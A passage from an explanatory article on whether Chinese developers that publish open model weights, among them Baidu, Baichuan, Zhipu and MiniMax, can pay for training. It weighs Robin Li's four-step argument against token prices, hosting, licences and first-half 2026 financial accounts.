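Prices are harder to compare than volumes because some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same work. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison found was the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives an average cost of $2.11 per task and describes the model as slow and very wordy. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that a task still cost 2.8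 times as much with Claude Opus 5.5. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives average costs per task from that summer of $0.95 for Kimi K3, $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. The open model was the cheapest in both comparisons, though Kimi K3 cost only slightly less than Sol.

These figures also bear on Li's argument that an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, and therefore more computing for every answer. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't check whether open models need more parameters. More parameters no longer necessarily mean more computing, because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. One of Alibaba's has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time. If open models did need far more computing,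 their prices should be higher, unless the developers are selling at a loss.

A cloud company also needs permission to sell access to a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to Artificial Analysis, so a host has to read the terms first.

Chinese state media give much larger totals for use. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also reported that Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, or about 17 trillion a day. China as a whole used over 500 trillion tokens a day, but that total doesn't separate open models from closed ones. The numbers show that many people use these models, but not that the models are good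 or that anyone makes money from them. The download total also isn't a count of users, since a single developer can download the same file many times.

### Why some users still run their own

The two users in Caixin's 2024 feature chose their models for reasons beyond the price of a token. Liu Ming, the designer, started in June 2023 with a Chinese open model, Nvidia graphics chips and free software from the code-sharing site GitHub. He almost certainly didn't keep his chips busy all day, yet he found closed models too expensive. This is probably because a designer needs good graphics chips anyway, so he would already have paid for the computing power, like the Linux user in Li's comparison.

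Xue Dong's team cared about privacy as well as cost. Their chatbot, MindChat, offers psychological assessment and counselling, so users type in things they might not tell a friend. A commercial service, even a cheaper one, would have received those conversations. In July 2023 the team released three versions of MindChat based on open models.

Caixin also mentioned concern about depending on Baidu's platforms, both for API access and for data ownership. The developer of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, whereas someone who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using the same version for years. Li's cost argument applies only to the first of three reasons that Jiang Xingqun, BOE's co-chief technology officer, gave state television for choosing an open model: it was free, BOE could adapt it closely to its factories, and the data stayed inside the company.

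## Can a company that gives its model away pay for the next one?

So far, companies that give their models away have been able to pay for new ones, but mostly with money from investors or from another business. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese start-ups that publish their model weights and financial accounts, spent far more on research in the first half of 2026 than they earned from customers. Baidu has also published weights since June 2025, though apparently not those of its largest recent models.

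### The argument in four steps

Li made his argument about money in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Training a leading model is expensive.
2. The people who use the model have to pay for the training.
3. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the model without paying its developer.
4. The developer then runs short of computing power and talent, and its next model suffers.

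Before the dispute began, Li already believed that users must pay. In an interview from March 2023, republished in NetEase's *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (2026), he said that a product customers would not pay for had little value to Baidu. He said less about other companies serving the model, though the argument depends on this, because a developer that publishes its weights can still sell access to the model and earns too little only if another company undercuts it.

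Undercutting could greatly delay the point at which a developer recovers its training costs. The invented server from the cost example, at 90% utilisation, produces a million tokens for 4.4 yuan. A developer that charges 12 yuan keeps 7.6, so it pays off a training bill of 1 billion yuan after selling about 132 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, the volume Li gave for Ernie in 2024, that takes a little over four months. But another company could download the model, run it on equally busy machines and charge 6 yuan. If the developer had to match that price, it would keep 1.6 yuan and need about 20 months, by which time the model would be out of date.

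Alibaba's cloud income gets round the second step, but only a company with a large cloud business can rely on it.

Zhou and Fu expected the money to come from applications. Applications may well make money for the companies that build them, but Zhou's 360 and Fu's Cheetah owe nothing to a developer whose weights they download for free. Application revenue funds the next model only if the company earning it also trains models or buys access from one that does. Zhou more or less accepted this when he defended charging by the token.

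In 2023 Baichuan kept its larger model closed, so competitors could undercut it only on the small ones. A developer can also sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, or write a licence that requires large hosting companies to pay.

### DeepSeek and the cost of training

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek seemed to have refuted the claim that training is expensive. Its model, whose weights it published, was widely reported to have cost about $6 million. Li replied on 11 February at the World Governments Summit in Dubai that someone might find a $6 million shortcut, but only after having "already spent billions to figure out which way is the right way" (Fan, 2025, *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels*). He wanted companies to keep investing in chips, data centres and cloud infrastructure.

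Li was right that the $6 million was not the whole cost. It covered the final training run of the model R1 was built on, but not the earlier research and failed experiments. But his answer makes it harder to see how a company that gives its model away can pay for the next one. If it spends billions finding the right approach and then publishes the result, its competitors can skip most of the search. DeepSeek could publish anyway because its founder's hedge fund paid for the work. Li's four steps don't account for a backer who doesn't need the money back soon.

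He also said in Dubai that inference costs could fall by more than 90% in a year. Prices tend to follow costs, so a developer that relies on API fees, whether its model is open or closed, would have to sell about ten times as many tokens each year to keep its income steady.

### Baidu changes its policy

Three days after Li spoke in Dubai, Baidu announced that it would make its next model, Ernie 4.5, open source from 30 June. On the results call of 18 February, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening the best models helps people adopt them. In 2024 he had said that one more open model from Baidu would make little difference. That may have been true for the market, which already had plenty of open models, but by 2025 Baidu needed the attention.

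Baidu's position had weakened. Fortune reported in March 2025 that chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken Ernie Bot in popularity, and that developers abroad paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. Apple had considered Baidu as its AI partner for iPhones in China but was reportedly looking at others, above all Alibaba (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). Baidu's cloud revenue rose 26% in the last quarter of 2024, driven by developers who wanted computing power, while advertising was weak. Baidu was therefore coming to resemble Alibaba, which could gain from a free model if the model brought customers to its cloud.

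In March Baidu also made every tier of its chatbot free, including its new reasoning model, Ernie X1. That meant giving up the chatbot's subscription income, whether or not the weights were open. Baidu had also built DeepSeek's R1 into its search engine, which made it one of the companies in Li's third step.

Baidu opened its Ernie 4.5 series on 30 June 2025, the same day that Huawei opened some of its Pangu models. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at a Tsinghua University institute for AI governance, welcomed both releases in *AI开源重塑国际科技合作格局* (2025). She argued that small developers would start from cheap open models while larger companies would pay for tailored services, and she described the Chinese approach as an open ecosystem around a closed core. Zhou and Fu are not known to have commented on Baidu's reversal.

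"Open ecosystem, closed core" fairly describes what Baidu did next. In early November 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed collections of open models for Ernie 4.5 and Ernie 5.5 Flash but none for Ernie 5.0 or 5.1, the flagships in between, so Baidu has probably kept those two closed. Baidu is not known to have explained why, but an obvious reason is that it sells access to them.

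Baidu's newest model, Ernie 5.5 Flash, is open. On 5 November 2026 the company published a "base" version, trained on 33.5 trillion tokens of text but not trained further to follow instructions. Baidu wrote in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) that this "spares more developers the cost of large-scale pre-training", so that they can spend their money on the tasks they care about. Li had complained in July 2024 that downloaders must do the rest of the training themselves, which Baidu now presents as an advantage.

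A version ready for use followed within a week. Baidu began selling access to Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview through its cloud platform on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It published the weights on 24 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). That licence lets any other cloud company host the model and charge for it without paying Baidu, so Baidu was the only seller for 13 days.

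Baidu had already changed its strategy in 2025, before the November release that ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) treated as the decisive change. The release also goes less far than the headline suggests. "Flash" usually means a lighter and cheaper model, and Ernie 5.5 Flash uses only 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters for each token. Baidu can give such a model away and still charge for a larger one, which leaves Li some room to say that he still sells his best work.

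### Baichuan narrows to medicine

In April 2025 Wang narrowed Baichuan to medicine, which reduced the amount of general training it had to pay for. Baichuan built its medical model M2, released openly that August, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of training a new one from scratch, so Alibaba had already paid for the most expensive part of the work.

In January 2026 Baichuan released the weights of its next medical model, Baichuan-M3. Nine days later it released M3 Plus through a paid API. Hospitals and researchers can test Baichuan's work with the open model but have to pay for the better version, the same arrangement Baichuan used in 2023 in a larger market.

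Medicine may suit this arrangement better than most fields. A hospital worried about wrong answers has a reason to buy from the developer, who can correct the model and take some responsibility for it, which a cheap host can't easily do. But hospitals also have strong reasons to keep patients' records on their own machines, which favours the free version. Baichuan is private and doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether M3 Plus earns enough to pay for an M4.

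### 360 and Cheetah Mobile earn their money elsewhere

360 has published models, but its best-known open model, Light-R1, depended on another company's work. 360's researchers made this reasoning model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and released it in March 2025. Zhou had recommended this approach a year earlier.

Zhou's company, 360, now sells AI mainly as part of security. In November 2026 the financial site CFi.CN summarised brokers' research on 360's system for finding and testing software flaws. The system reportedly reproduced 99.4% of the flaws in CyberGym, a public test, and had found more than 15,000 new ones. The brokers wrote that sales were speeding up, but the summary includes no sales figure. It is also unclear whose model the system runs on.

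360, which files its accounts under its Chinese name, 三六零 (2026), had revenue of 6.32 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 4%, and a net profit of 324 million yuan after a loss the year before. It attributed the improvement to higher sales and lower marketing costs. Its main results don't list AI separately. 360 could probably afford to train more models than it does, but has chosen to put its money into products.

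Fu had been a small open-model developer himself before the quarrel. Cheetah's robot maker, OrionStar, published the weights of its 14-billion-parameter model in January 2024. Since then robots have become the growing part of his business. Cheetah's "robotics and others" revenue rose 48% to 62.2 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the total, according to ChinaTechNews' *Cheetah Mobile Announces Third Quarter 2026 Unaudited Consolidated Financial Results* (2026). Some of that growth came from UFACTORY, a maker of robotic arms that Cheetah bought in July 2025.

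Cheetah reported no separate income from models, and its robot business still loses money, with an adjusted operating loss of 23.9 million yuan, about half the loss of a year earlier. The company as a whole made a net profit of 63.4 million yuan only because it sold a stake in a games-related business. Fu's applications therefore don't yet cover their own costs, let alone the cost of developing the next version of someone else's model.

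### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn

Companies that train leading models and publish the weights are a better test. Zhipu, known in English as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and MiniMax makes text and video models. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published their first half-year accounts as public companies in August. For comparison, the table converts Zhipu's figures from yuan to dollars at the rate in The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*.

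| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Share from APIs and related business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross profit | $38 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers (mostly computing), covered 12% of research spending at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax. The adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, grew at both companies. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculated that Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from the year before, less than a third of the increase in its research spending.

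On these numbers, Li was right that users of open models don't yet pay for the training. The accounts give less support to his idea that others will take the business. Zhipu's API revenue rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million in a year. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and August while the number of tokens it served grew more than fortyfold, as 李 (2026) reported in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Its cost of producing a token fell by about 80%. If hosts with free copies of the GLM models had been setting the price, Zhipu could hardly have doubled it.

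One possible explanation is that customers prefer to buy from the developer, who has the newest version first and knows how to run it. Another is that other hosts were short of chips. The average price also rises when customers move to newer, more expensive models, so the price of any one model may have changed much less. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of only 24.6%, which may mean that competition still holds prices down.

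Zhipu's customers also moved in the direction Li would have expected. Installing models on customers' own machines, the business Fu had described to investors, brought in 13.5% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 85% a year earlier. Revenue from these installations fell by a fifth, but revenue from the shared service grew by many times that amount. Most of the growth came from programmers, whose coding tools use very large numbers of tokens.

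Zhipu's August revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion on the same measure in early July. Huxiu calculated that the company took in about 900 million yuan in August, nearly as much as in the whole first half. At the first half's API margin, that would leave a gross profit of about 220 million yuan for the month, against average monthly research spending of 355 million. Gross profit would then cover more than half of Zhipu's research spending if that spending stayed the same, but it will probably rise because the company is already training a larger model.

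MiniMax's results give some support to the idea that applications can pay. Its own products, chiefly the video generator Hailuo AI, brought in $43 million in the first half, twice as much as a year before. But its income from APIs and business services grew eightfold in the same period and overtook its income from products (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). The founder, Yan Junjie, told investors that annualized revenue was more than $800 million in August, about 80% of it from businesses. He planned to cut the cost of inference for the next model, M3.1, to about a third of what M3 had cost at launch and to pass the savings on in lower prices (刘, 2026, *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*).

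In the meantime, shareholders pay. Zhipu sold new shares in July for about HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan), enough for six years of research at the rate it spent in the first half. Publishing weights evidently did not put these investors off, but they could change their minds. By 31 August the shares had fallen 60% from their June peak and closed at HK$1,195, below the HK$1,588 at which Zhipu had sold the new ones.

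None of this isolates the effect of openness. Neither company separates its income from open models from its income from closed ones, and OpenAI has also lost billions of dollars while keeping its best models closed. A fair comparison would need a closed Chinese developer of about the same size that publishes its own accounts. Baidu's Ernie business, which was closed until June 2025, would have been a good candidate, but Baidu did not publish a separate profit or loss for it.
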